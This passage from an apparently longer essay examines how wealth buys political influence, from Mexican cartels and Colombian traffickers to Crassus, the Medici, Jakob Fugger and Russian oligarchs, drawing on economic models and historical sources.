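Drug buyers mostly pay in cash, which piles up. In 2007 police found more than $200 million in notes at the Mexico City house of a businessman they accused of importing ingredients for methamphetamine. Traffickers also use banks. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012, after American prosecutors found that cartels had laundered at least $881 million through it.

Freezing cartel money has had a limited effect. In June 2020 Mexico froze about 2,000 bank accounts linked to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and closed several of its businesses, according to La Razón's *CJNG, 16 años de poder criminal a escala global* (2026), but the group kept growing. A cartel can replace frozen money as long as it keeps selling drugs.

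Cartels spend some of their revenue on bribes. In April 2026 American prosecutors charged the governor of the Mexican state of Sinaloa, Rubén Rocha Moya, and nine other current and former officials with helping the Chapitos, a faction of the Sinaloa cartel led by sons of the trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. *Governor Of Sinaloa And Nine Other Current And Former Mexican Officials Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that the state's deputy attorney general received about $11,000 a month to protect members from arrest and warn them of planned operations. *US charges governor of Mexico's Sinaloa state and 9 others* (Scannell and Rios, 2026) reports allegations that a police commander in Culiacán, the state capital, took about $41,000 a month to share among his colleagues, and that he let the Chapitos use patrol cars and radios.

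No court has tested these claims, and Rocha Moya denies them. *Federal Prosecutors Charge Sinaloa's Governor, a Senator, a Mayor* (2026), published in the newsletter The Bureau, reports that the indictment includes photographs of handwritten bribe lists seized in Mexico. If the figures are right, the Chapitos spent roughly half a million dollars a year bribing the police of a city of about 800,000 people. Meta spends enough on Mark Zuckerberg's security each year to cover that for more than 40 years.

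Threats help to keep the price low. Traffickers offer officials *plata o plomo*, silver or lead, and three economists, Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, analysed this choice in *Plata o Plomo?* (2006). In a simple version, taking a bribe costs an official c, which includes the risk of prison. If he refuses, he suffers harm h with probability p. He accepts any bribe b for which

b ≥ c − p × h.

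Suppose an official would demand at least $10,000 a month to cooperate with a cartel that made no threats. If he believes that refusing carries a 10 per cent chance each month of harm he would pay $80,000 to avoid, the threat reduces the bribe he needs by $8,000, to $2,000. A rich person without gunmen would have to pay the same official five times as much.

### Recruits and weapons

Cartels can hire gunmen for less where other work is scarce. Marginal Revolution's *The real China shock came to Mexico* (2019) quotes research by Melissa Dell and two other economists on Mexican factory jobs lost to Chinese competition. The losses increased cocaine trafficking and violence, particularly where international criminal groups already operated, because these groups made it easy for unemployed men to find criminal work.

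The best-known estimate of the cartels' size comes from Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, a model that the journal Science published. It represents 150 cartels, and the membership Cᵢ of each one changes according to

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σⱼ SᵢⱼCᵢCⱼ − ωCᵢ².

The terms stand for recruitment, arrests, killings by rival cartels and dropouts. C is the total membership of all cartels, and Sᵢⱼ measures how much cartels i and j fight each other. The model gives 175,000 members in 2022. In 2021 the cartels recruited about 19,300 people, or 370 a week, and lost 6,500 to killings and 5,700 to arrests.

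Rojas (2023) objects in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* that the total depends on an assumed ratio of the cartels' losses to their size. Nobody counts dead cartel members, so the model treats 10 per cent of the people murdered or missing in Mexico, and 5 per cent of those imprisoned there, as cartel members. The published range of 160,000 to 185,000 members comes from varying these assumptions only modestly, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

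The paper's title also overstates its findings. The model projects that cartel membership would grow by 26 per cent between 2022 and 2027 on existing trends. It would grow by only 6 per cent if arrests doubled, and would fall by 11 per cent if recruitment halved. More arrests would therefore help a good deal, though less than reducing recruitment. Part of that difference comes from the equation, which fixes total arrests at η however large the cartels become but lets recruitment grow with membership.

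Weapons are a smaller obstacle. About 70 per cent of the guns that Mexico recovered and had traced between 2014 and 2018 came from the United States, where someone with a clean record can buy rifles for a cartel. Larger groups also need specialists to turn money into equipment. In April 2026 Mexican forces arrested a man they accused of managing the Jalisco group's funds for buying weapons, aircraft and property, according to El Financiero's *‘Año negro’ para el CJNG* (2026).

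Like other paymasters, cartels can lose control of the men they hire. The Gulf cartel recruited deserters from Mexico's special forces in the late 1990s. By 2010, they had become a rival cartel, the Zetas, and were at war with the Gulf cartel.

In October 2019 soldiers in Culiacán captured Ovidio Guzmán, one of El Chapo's sons. Hundreds of gunmen blocked roads and attacked soldiers until the government let him go. The gunmen controlled that one decision despite the army's opposition, but only temporarily. Soldiers captured him again in January 2023, and Mexico extradited him that September.

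### Taxes and elections

A group that holds a district can fund its occupation with money taken from the people there, much as the East India Company paid its soldiers from Bengal's taxes. Mexican cartels extort money from shops, farms and mines, and they also steal fuel. Neither source of income depends on drug buyers abroad. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues cite an estimate by Pemex, the state oil company, that cartel-directed fuel theft costs it $1.6 billion a year.

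Some groups offer services in return. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Lessing describes criminal organisations across Latin America that settle disputes, enforce property rights and sometimes provide welfare. He adds that the state is never entirely absent, and residents still have some rights as citizens. La Razón reported that the Jalisco group gives out food parcels and promises to drive away other criminals. Such gifts may win some support, but people who live among gunmen have good reasons to appear grateful even if they are not.

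Cartels also try to choose the officials they will deal with. Election campaigns are a good time to recruit or attack candidates, who usually have less protection than serving politicians, according to the Wilson Center's *Political Violence in Mexico's 2024 Elections*. The American indictment alleges that the Chapitos stole ballot boxes in Sinaloa in 2021 and kidnapped or threatened Rocha Moya's opponents after he promised to appoint officials friendly to them. If this is true, they relied more on force than on campaign spending.

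### Hiding, bribing and fighting

Traffickers would usually rather avoid the state than defeat it. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing distinguishes between hiding from the state, bribing it and fighting it. Hiding and bribery let traffickers operate quietly, while fighting generally brings more repression. A cartel may still fight if the state attacks it just as hard when it is peaceful, because it has little to lose by fighting. Violence can also make bribes cheaper or pressure leaders to change a law.

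Traffickers who use violence to change a law face the same free-rider problem that Olson saw in political spending, because an end to extraditions also helps traffickers who planted no bombs. Lessing found such violence more common in Colombia, where traffickers had organised together early on, than in Mexico.

Pablo Escobar, who led Colombia's Medellín cartel, tried ordinary politics first. He paid for houses and football pitches in poor districts of Medellín, and in 1982 he was elected to Congress as an alternate, who sits when the main member is absent. The next year the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, denounced him as a trafficker, a newspaper reported again on his 1976 drugs arrest, and Congress lifted his immunity. Escobar left politics in January 1984. His gunmen murdered Lara Bonilla that April, and the government responded by approving extraditions to the United States.

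Escobar then fought the state over extradition. In 1989 his men murdered a leading presidential candidate, Luis Carlos Galán, and blew up an airliner with 107 people on board. In June 1991 an assembly writing a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians, and Escobar surrendered to a comfortable prison he had helped design. He had won a major concession, at least partly by terror. But he kept running his business from the prison and had associates killed there, and he escaped in 1992 when the government tried to move him. Rivals and former partners helped the police hunt him, and the police shot him dead in December 1993. Colombia restored extradition in 1997.

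The rival Cali cartel preferred bribery, although it also murdered people. Its leaders, the brothers Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, owned a large chain of pharmacies and paid politicians and police officers. They gave about $6 million to Ernesto Samper's successful 1994 presidential campaign, but had no legal way to make him protect them in return. Recordings that revealed the payment became public within days of the election. Samper denied knowing about the money, and Congress cleared him in 1996. By then, under heavy American pressure, his government had arrested both brothers. Colombia later extradited them to the United States, where they forfeited claims to $2.1 billion in assets.

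### Paramilitaries who delivered votes

Colombia's right-wing paramilitaries converted drug money into national influence more successfully. They fought left-wing guerrillas, often with landowners' support. One paramilitary leader said in 2000 that drugs provided about 70 per cent of the groups' income. The groups controlled many rural areas and could tell people there how to vote.

*The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) uses data from 1991 to 2006 to show that Colombian paramilitaries significantly affected elections for the legislature and the presidency. The paramilitaries also tended to survive in areas where they delivered votes to presidential candidates with similar views, especially where those candidates would otherwise have done badly. A president who benefits from these votes has less reason to send in the army. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an exchange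 in which the paramilitaries supplied votes and friendly legislators in return for laws they liked from the executive. Votes in Congress are consistent with such a bargain, but they do not prove it. The paramilitaries also chose where to operate, so some of the difference between areas may have other causes.

This was partial state capture, in which private actors shape a state's laws and decisions from within for their own benefit. Colombian courts later convicted dozens of members of Congress over links with the paramilitaries. About 30,000 paramilitary fighters demobilised on lenient terms between 2003 and 2006. Without their armies, the paramilitary leaders could not stop President Álvaro Uribe from extraditing 14 of them to the United States in May 2008.

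### How crackdowns and elections move territory

Mexican cartels hold territory less securely than their wealth might suggest, because local politics can disrupt their control. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Dell (2015) compared towns where PAN, the party leading a national crackdown on trafficking, barely won mayoral elections with towns where it barely lost, which should be similar in most other ways. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow victories. The evidence suggests that the crackdowns weakened local traffickers and that rivals then tried to replace them. Dell also used a model of the road network to show that these victories diverted drug traffic and violence to other routes.

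Trejo and Ley, in *Votes, Drugs, and Violence*, trace Mexico's cartel violence to the country's transition to democracy. Under one-party rule, traffickers could rely on protection from state police and officials. When opposition parties began winning governorships, they replaced many of these police and officials, and cartels built private militias to defend themselves. Traffickers had paid particular officials for protection, so those payments lost much of their value when the officials left.

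Between 2007 and 2012 Mexico had 311 murders, attempted murders, kidnappings and public death threats against local officials, candidates and party activists. In *High-Profile Criminal Violence*, Trejo and Ley (2019) argue that cartels did this, even though bribery attracts less attention, because they wanted to control local governments. According to them, cartels attacked where a hostile federal government had left politicians unprotected.

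More revenue can also make territory harder to hold. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020), by Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo, found that cocaine seizures in Colombia, which made the remaining drugs more valuable, increased violence in Mexico. The effect was larger where several cartels operated. A valuable route attracts rivals, who can also spend drug money on gunmen.

### The Sinaloa and Jalisco groups in 2026

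Events since 2024 show how much territorial control depends on organisation. In July 2024 the Chapitos kidnapped Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, and flew him to the United States, where police arrested him. The cartel split into two factions that were still at war in late 2026. By then about 23 per cent of Mexico's troops were deployed in Sinaloa, according to ETV Bharat's *Mexico’s Most Powerful Cartels Adapt* (2026). Even so, both factions replaced arrested members by recruiting younger people.

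Soldiers fatally wounded the Jalisco group's leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, on 22 February 2026. His followers responded with attacks across 20 states, and more than 70 people died. The group has a stricter chain of command than its rival, and Oseguera's stepson took over without an internal war. By November the authorities had captured at least 13 senior figures in the state of Jalisco, but the group still operated in at least 28 of Mexico's 32 states, according to Récord's *Tras la muerte de ‘El Mencho’ suman 13 mandos del CJNG detenidos* (2026). A security consultant quoted there suspects that the new leader let some of the arrests happen to remove people disloyal to him.

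Sinaloa's governor, Rocha Moya, took leave after the American charges and returned in August. ABC News' *Mexican governor indicted by the US seeks leave again* (2026) reported that he left again after one day because his own party objected. Mexico's foreign ministry said the extradition request lacked sufficient evidence. On 20 November, Mexican forces captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, an ally of the Mayos faction, in an operation that killed 20 people, according to Infobae's *Derek Maltz, exjefe de la DEA, insiste en que Rocha Moya* (2026).

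The state could therefore reach almost any cartel leader if it tried hard enough. But Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told ETV Bharat that the state had still not regained the territory cartels had seized or broken their hold on businesses and politicians. Murders had fallen, but disappearances and extortion had not.

### Why no cartel governs a large country

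Cartels are rich compared with a town but poor compared with a national government. RAND's estimate of $6.6 billion in cartel revenue was less than 3 per cent of what Mexico's federal government spent in 2010, and rival cartels split that money. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that the Jalisco group had about 31,000 members in 2022, while Mexico's armed forces and National Guard had more than 300,000.

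Most cartels also seem not to want to run a national government. Traffickers need ports, roads, banks and a stable currency, which the state already provides, and a cartel that took over would have to pay for schools and pensions. Bribing a few officials costs far less. Lessing points out that civil wars often end in formal concessions or a rebel victory, but drug wars almost never do, because cartels usually fight for profits. Their failure to conquer a country is therefore weak evidence about what the same money could do for someone who wanted to rule. Escobar and the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers are better evidence, since they did want something from the national government and could not hold on to what they got.

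Traffickers have come closest to national power in smaller countries. In Bolivia, they helped finance a military coup in July 1980, and the new government protected them. The United States and other governments isolated it, and fellow officers forced its leader, General Luis García Meza, from power after 13 months. In Honduras, traffickers paid Juan Orlando Hernández, president from 2014 to 2022. An American jury convicted him of drug trafficking in 2024, but President Trump pardoned him the next year. The money did not keep his backers safe. His government extradited traffickers to the United States while he was taking bribes, and several traffickers testified against him at his trial.

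## Financiers and rulers before the modern state

Drug traffickers could not sue a president who broke a corrupt bargain. Bankers who lent to kings ran a legal business, but they had a similar problem because the borrower controlled the courts. Some financiers still gained considerable power over rulers, and one banking family came to rule its own city.

### Crassus and the army he could afford

Marcus Crassus was one of the richest men in Rome in the first century BC. Plutarch's *Life of Crassus*, written about 150 years after his death, says his fortune grew from 300 talents to 7,100. He bought the property of men whom the dictator Sulla had executed. He also bought burning houses, and the houses next to them, cheaply from frightened owners.

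Crassus used his money to put people in his debt. He lent to friends without interest but relentlessly demanded repayment on time. When creditors tried to stop Julius Caesar leaving for a post in Spain, Crassus guaranteed 830 talents of his debts. In 70 BC, as one of Rome's two consuls, he feasted the public at 10,000 tables and gave out three months' grain. Aspects of History's *Crassus* describes his spending on rising politicians as an investment in gratitude. Plutarch thought Crassus was often more powerful inside Rome than Pompey, the leading general of the day, but attributed this more to fear than to favours.

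Crassus's wealth gave him influence rather than control. He needed Pompey's help to become consul. As censor in 65 BC, he wanted to make Egypt pay tribute to Rome, but his colleague opposed him and both men resigned. When he and Pompey won a second consulship in 55 BC, they relied on Caesar's support and on armed followers who attacked a rival candidate.

Crassus used to say that nobody was rich unless he could support an army out of his own fortune. His 7,100 talents met that standard. A legionary earned roughly 110 denarii a year and a talent was worth about 6,000, so his fortune would have covered the wages of seven legions for about ten years, if he could have sold everything at full value. But he needed public office to command legions lawfully, and victories to match the reputations of Pompey and Caesar. He had defeated the slave revolt led by Spartacus in 71 BC, but Pompey took much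 of the credit.

Crassus received the province of Syria through his second consulship and used it to attack Parthia, an empire to the east. In 53 BC Parthian horse archers destroyed his army near Carrhae, in what is now southern Turkey. Crassus suspected that the enemy's offer of talks was a trap, but his soldiers threatened him until he went, and the Parthians killed him.

Plutarch tells this as a lesson about greed and ambition, so he may have embellished it. Caesar's career still supports the same point about armies. Crassus's money had helped Caesar towards control by holding off his creditors, but in 49 BC Caesar marched on Rome with soldiers who had spent years winning battles and plunder under him.

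### How the Medici built a party

The Medici of Florence grew rich in the early fifteenth century as bankers to the pope. The families on their side were about as wealthy as their opponents, a group of older families that historians call the oligarchs. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, found that the typical family on the Medici side had 20,874 florins and the typical oligarch family 21,053. The Strozzi, who were oligarchs, had about 50 percent more than the Medici. The Alberti, who had been the pope's main bankers before the Medici, had ended up in exile.

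Padgett and Ansell mapped the marriages, business deals, loans and friendships among 92 leading families. Their findings and later events show how the Medici gained power.

1. **Loans.** Florence fought expensive wars between 1424 and 1433. Cosimo de' Medici, who ran the bank, lent the city large sums at good rates of interest. He also served for a year among the officials who managed its short-term debt, and his supporters dominated that office afterwards.
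2. **Tax favours.** War taxes were ruining many families, and citizens assessed their own neighbours. Newer families looked for a powerful neighbour who could help them get a lower assessment. Most oligarchs turned them away, but the Medici helped some of those in their own district.
3. **Marriage.** The Medici married into old families from other districts and did business with newer families near home. These allies had few ties to each other, so most of them could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici. Of the families in this position, 93 per cent joined the Medici party.
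4. **Electoral lists.** From 1328, according to Brown University, Florence chose its highest officials by screening candidates and then drawing names from bags. After 1434 the Medici made sure that their allies decided which names went into the bags.

The last step mattered because the governing council, the Signoria, had nine members and needed six votes to act. If Medici supporters made up 40 per cent of the names, a random draw would give them at least six seats about 10 per cent of the time. If they made up 80 per cent, the chance would rise to about 91 per cent. The real rules also reserved seats for particular districts and guilds, but the Medici could keep the lottery and still expect to get the six votes they needed.

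Before the Medici controlled the bags from which officials' names were drawn, the lottery could produce a Signoria that was friendly or hostile to them. In 1433 a hostile Signoria exiled Cosimo, who had already moved much of his wealth out of the city. A year later the draw produced a friendly one. The oligarchs' leader, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, told his allies to gather with their men and seize the government, but only some of them came, and many of those drifted away. The oligarchs' families had intermarried so much that several of the oligarchs had a claim to lead. Medici supporters quickly gathered to defend the Signoria, although Cosimo was still in Venice, and the city recalled him.

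Padgett and Ansell doubt that Cosimo planned any of this. They think the oligarchs' refusal to marry into certain families pushed the Medici into their unusual alliances, and that Cosimo realised only late how useful these were. Their information on family ties comes from a history of the two parties, so it covers committed supporters better than neutral families. They also do not show that the Medici could have managed without money, since a poor family could not have lent to the city. Money seems to have been necessary, but several other families also had enough of it.

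For sixty years the Medici had something close to control of Florence, but their power was not decisive. Cosimo's great-grandson Piero fled after a coup in November 1494. According to *For reasons of state* (2012), the new government executed five men in 1497 for plotting to bring him back. The family's bank collapsed at about the time Piero fled. It had been declining for decades, partly because its branches had lent too much to rulers such as Edward IV of England.

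Foreign armies twice returned the Medici to power in Florence. Spanish troops restored them in 1512, but the Florentines expelled them again in 1527. Pope Clement VII, himself a Medici, then made a bargain with the emperor Charles V, whose army besieged Florence for ten months until the city surrendered in 1530. Alessandro de' Medici became hereditary duke in 1532, nearly forty years after the bank had failed, and the family ruled until 1737. Money contributed indirectly, because the bank's profits had helped earlier Medici rise in the Church. The dukes had decisive power over the republicans they had defeated, but at first they depended on Charles, who kept garrisons in Tuscan fortresses until 1543.

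### Jakob Fugger and the election of 1519

Charles V became emperor partly because of the banker Jakob Fugger of Augsburg. Charles's grandfather, the emperor Maximilian I, owed Fugger about 350,000 guilders when he died in January 1519, according to Everything Everywhere's *Jakob Fugger*. Fugger was more likely to recover the money if Charles succeeded Maximilian. Seven German princes would choose the new emperor, and both Charles and his main rival, Francis I of France, offered them bribes.

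Charles's campaign cost 851,585 guilders, of which Fugger lent 543,385, Everything Everywhere reports. The Welsers, another Augsburg banking family, and three Italian firms lent the rest. Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Frankfurt and the election of the emperor* credits Fugger with the full 850,000, but the family's own chronology, *History of the Fugger family since 1367*, also gives his share as about two-thirds. It was a huge risk for him. When his heirs drew up the firm's accounts in 1527, his net share of it was 667,790 guilders, according to *Just how rich was Jakob Fugger really?*

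The electors chose Charles unanimously on 28 June 1519. They had reason to prefer a banker's promise of payment to a king's, so Fugger's credit probably helped as much as his cash. Nobody can say whether the money decided the result, because Charles was also the last emperor's grandson, many Germans did not want a French ruler, and troops in Habsburg pay were camped near Frankfurt, where the electors met.

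Fugger wanted income he could collect himself. *'Sponsored by Fugger'* describes how his family had long lent to the Habsburgs in return for silver from the mines at Schwaz in Tyrol. By 1521 Charles owed him about 600,000 guilders, and assigned him Tyrolean silver and copper to cover about 415,000 of that debt. The Fuggers later leased estates in Spain that included the mercury mines at Almadén. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 809,825 Guilders of Jacob Fugger* lists mercury among their rewards for financing Habsburg elections.

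In 1523 imperial officials accused Fugger of running illegal monopolies. He wrote to Charles, reminded him who had paid for his crown, and asked for his money back. Charles stopped the case. This was successful wealth defence, and Fugger had earlier had real influence over the choice of emperor. But he had no control over what Charles did as emperor, including how much Charles spent on wars.

Those wars eventually damaged the firm. Fugger's nephew Anton kept lending, partly because refusing might have cost him the money he had already lent. Charles's son, Philip II of Spain, suspended payments to his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. The historian Richard Ehrenberg estimated that the Fuggers lost about 8 million guilders on Habsburg loans by the mid-seventeenth century, when the firm closed. The family kept the land and noble titles it had acquired while the firm was profitable.

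### Why a king could refuse to pay

A banker who won a judgment against a king would have needed the king's own officers to enforce it, so a lender's main threat was to stop lending. The economist Yoram Barzel argued in *Confiscation by the Ruler* (1992) that an absolute ruler will sooner or later repudiate his debts, so it is puzzling that anyone lends to him. Veitch argued in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (1986) that both lenders and rulers could have been acting rationally.

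A simple model shows when that threat works. Suppose the king owes D, and the lender has other property worth S that the king could seize. If the king pays, he can keep borrowing, which is worth b to him each year. He values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. He will pay as long as

D + S ≤ δb / (1 − δ).

If b is 20 and δ is 0.9, the limit on the right-hand side is 180, so a lender who is owed 100 and has another 50 within the king's reach is safe. If a rival banker could supply half the benefit, b falls to 10 and the limit to 90, and the king does better by defaulting. A king who is losing a war and may not survive it cares less about future loans, which lowers δ. With δ at 0.5 and b at 20, the limit is only 20. Dorn notes in *From credit to debt* that medieval rulers borrowed mainly to get through periods of heavy spending, notably wars, so their debts were often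 largest when they were least likely to repay.

### Lenders whom rulers ruined

| Financier | Ruler | Service | Outcome | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and Peruzzi banks, Florence | Edward III of England | Loans for war with France | Edward stopped paying; both banks failed in the 1340s | Influence |
| Knights Templar | Philip IV of France | Loans; care of the royal treasure | Mass arrests in 1307; the pope dissolved the order in 1312 | Influence |
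| Jacques Coeur | Charles VII of France | Loans to reconquer Normandy | Arrest in 1451; confiscation; died abroad | Influence |
| Nicolas Fouquet | Louis XIV of France | Ran royal finances, borrowing in his own name | Arrest in 1661; died in prison | Influence |

The Bardi and Peruzzi had the most protection because they lived outside Edward III's kingdom, so he could refuse to pay them but could not arrest them at home. The chronicler Giovanni Villani wrote that Edward owed them about 1.5 million florins together. The historian Edwin Hunt thinks that figure is far too high and that the Peruzzi were already losing money elsewhere, so the default may not have been the main cause of their failure. By Padgett and Ansell's figures, both families were again among the six richest in Florence by 1427.

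The Templars were within Philip's reach. They were a military order with fortified houses, but few of their members in France were fighting men, and royal officers arrested them across the country on the same morning. Philip accused them of heresy, which made it dangerous to defend them. Historians disagree about how far he acted for money, and the pope gave most of the order's property to another order, the Hospitallers. But Philip had expelled France's Jews and seized their property the year before the arrests. Koyama (2010) describes a similar pattern in England, where the crown regulated and taxed Jewish moneylenders until the system collapsed, and Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290.

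Coeur and Fouquet fell soon after their kings' need for money eased. Charles VII won back Normandy in 1450, the year before he arrested Coeur. Many courtiers stood to gain from Coeur's conviction because they owed him money. France made peace with Spain in 1659, and Louis XIV arrested Fouquet two years later. Fouquet had fortified an island off Brittany and written instructions for his friends to resist if the government arrested him, but none of them did.

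### What protected other lenders

Lenders were safer when they acted together. Genoese bankers moved Philip II's money to his army in the Netherlands, but stopped after he suspended debt payments in 1575. His unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp in November 1576, and he reached a settlement with the bankers the next year. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014), the economists Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth found that most of Philip's lenders profited in the long run, despite his defaults. The Genoese could defend their wealth by making Philip negotiate over his debts, but they could not make him end his wars.

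Creditors went further in Genoa itself, where the republic's lenders formed the Bank of Saint George in 1407 and collected many of the city's taxes to pay themselves. From 1453 the bank also governed Corsica, with its own officials and soldiers, because the republic could not afford to. The bank had real control there, but suppressing rebellions was a constant expense, and it gave the island back in 1562.

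English lenders eventually got protection from Parliament. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying the London goldsmiths who had lent to him, and several went bankrupt. After the revolution of 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and guaranteed loans to the government, so the king could no longer cancel a debt on his own. Many members of Parliament also belonged to the same propertied class as the lenders. People then lent the government far more, and the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast found that its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

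## How states have subdued oligarchs and billionaires

English lenders were fairly safe once Parliament could stop the king from cancelling his debts. The businessmen who grew rich after communism collapsed in Eastern Europe had no such protection, yet for about ten years some of them seemed to control their governments.

### Buying laws after communism

This was a form of state capture, which Colombia's paramilitaries also partly achieved. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) studies the kind that firms buy with private payments to officials and politicians. A firm captures a small part of the state when it bribes legislators to change a rule, whereas bribing an inspector to ignore the rule is ordinary administrative corruption.

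In 1999, interviewers asked managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries whether private payments to parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly affected their firm. The share of firms affected, averaged across these institutions as a measure of state capture, was 32 per cent in both Russia and Ukraine and 7 per cent in Hungary. It was also low in Belarus and Uzbekistan, where dictators left less political influence for firms to buy.

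Hellman and Kaufmann report in *State Capture in Transition* that firms making such payments grew more than twice as fast as other firms in high-capture countries, but had little advantage elsewhere. They were also over five times as likely to say that their property had become more secure. Other firms suffered, since business as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones. These are correlations from a survey, and firms already growing quickly have more money for bribes.

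Older firms with ties to the state often had influence without paying for it. Newer firms paid officials for what the state failed to provide to everyone, including protection for their property. But this protection was worth much less if the officials who sold it lost power.

### Russia's loans-for-shares sales

In 1995 President Boris Yeltsin's government was short of cash. Under a scheme called loans for shares, banks and companies lent it money in return for the right to manage its stakes in large companies. After September 1996 the lenders could sell the shares, recover their loans from the proceeds and keep 30 per cent of any profit, according to The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note*. In practice they mostly sold the shares to themselves.

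Some banks bid in auctions they ran themselves. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Uneximbank won a stake in the mining company Norilsk Nickel although a rival had bid nearly twice as much. A company backed by Menatep, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, bought 78 per cent of the oil company Yukos for $309.1 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Banks Buy Control of 2 Leading Oil Firms*.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but argues that most prices were in line with international practice. The stakes were a small fraction of the market, and Soviet-era factory managers gained more from privatisation than the oligarchs did. He also found that the oligarchs' firms later performed far better than comparable state companies.

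The new owners risked losing their stakes if the Communists won the presidential election of 1996. The Communists had just won the parliamentary election on a promise to renationalise industry, and The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans for Buddies* noted that the government could still buy back the stakes until September. Leading bankers paid for much of Yeltsin's campaign, and television channels controlled by two of them, Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, promoted him heavily. Yeltsin had under 10 per cent support in January polls, but he won the July runoff by 54 per cent to 40.

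The money probably helped, but Yeltsin also had the advantages of office, and many voters feared his Communist opponent. He paid overdue wages and pensions and received a large loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Two of his backers then got senior government jobs. In 1997 the oligarchs fell out over the sale of a telecommunications company and used their media to attack one another. They had won valuable favours but had no common organisation through which to govern.

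### Tax claims, arrests and forced sales

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. That July he told leading businessmen that "you have yourselves formed this very state", according to Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*. Many people took him to be offering a bargain in which the businessmen could keep their property if they stayed out of politics.

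Gusinsky had spent three days in prison in June. In July he agreed to sell his media company to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, and an annex to the contract promised to end the criminal case against him. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Russia had used his detention to pressure him into selling. Berezovsky, who had helped Putin to power but then criticised him, went into exile later that year and gave up his stake in Russia's main television channel.

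Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and paid for opposition parties. The state used three tools against him.

Russian officials used a tax claim and an arrest to subdue Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the owner of the oil company Yukos. Yukos had reduced its taxes by trading through companies in low-tax regions. Other oil companies did the same, so officials could choose which to pursue. They eventually demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos. Agents seized Khodorkovsky on his plane in October 2003, shortly before the first big tax bill, and he spent ten years in custody. His arrest kept him from organising a defence and frightened his managers.

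The third tool was a forced sale. A court froze Yukos's assets, so the company could not sell them to pay the tax. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main oil-producing subsidiary for about $9.4 billion to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. The European Court criticised the penalties and the speed of enforcement, but did not find that Russia had brought the tax case to destroy Yukos. An arbitration panel in The Hague disagreed and in 2014 awarded the former majority owners $50 billion, which Russia has not paid.

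### Why the owners could not combine

The oligarchs might have been strong enough to resist if they had acted together. *Dictators and oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models a weak ruler, whom any single oligarch can overthrow, and a strong one, whom the oligarchs can remove only if they all agree. The 2008 version of the paper shows that a weak ruler lets the oligarchs prey on one another, while a strong one restrains them but takes the property of individual oligarchs. No ruler can credibly promise both to restrain the oligarchs and to leave their property alone.

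A simple example shows why it is so hard for wealthy owners to agree to revolt. Suppose ten owners have $10 billion each, and the ruler takes one fortune a year at random. An owner who stays quiet expects to lose $1 billion this year. A revolt succeeds only if all ten join, and anyone who joins a failed revolt loses everything. If an owner thinks each of the other nine is 95 per cent likely to join, the revolt has a 63 per cent chance of success (0.95⁹), so joining costs him $3.7 billion on average. He should join only if he is about 99 per cent sure of each of them. Staying quiet is riskier over several years, but it also gives him time to move money abroad or buy a victim's assets cheaply.

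### Russian seizures since 2022

Staying out of opposition politics no longer reliably protects Russian owners. Seizures increased sharply after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although estimates of the total come from different sources and may not cover the same cases.

| Period | Cases counted | Roubles | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2025 | All | 4.3 trillion | Ukrainian foreign intelligence |
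| 2025 | All | Over 3.1 trillion | Ukrainian foreign intelligence |
| 2025 | Corruption cases | 1.1 trillion | Russian law firm NSP |
| January–August 2026 | Private assets seized through the courts | 980 billion | Russian law firm NSP |

The Ukrainian figures in UNN's *In 2025, Russia nationalized private assets worth over 3 trillion rubles* come from a party to the war. They fit NSP's figures fairly well, because The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026) put the corruption cases at about a third of the 2025 total. Adding the 2026 figure from The Moscow Times' Russian service gives about 5.3 trillion roubles since 2022, or some $73 billion at the June 2026 exchange rate.

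In what seems to be the largest recent seizure, Russia took assets worth 550 billion roubles ($7.59 billion) linked to Vadim Moshkovich, the founder of the farming company Ros Agro (The Moscow Times, *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet*, 2026). Prosecutors said he broke a ban on doing business while he sat in the upper house of parliament between 2006 and 2014, which he denies. The usual ten-year time limit did not apply because Russia's Constitutional Court had lifted it in 2024 for corruption cases of this kind. An affiliate of a state bank was managing the company within days of the court's decision to seize the assets.

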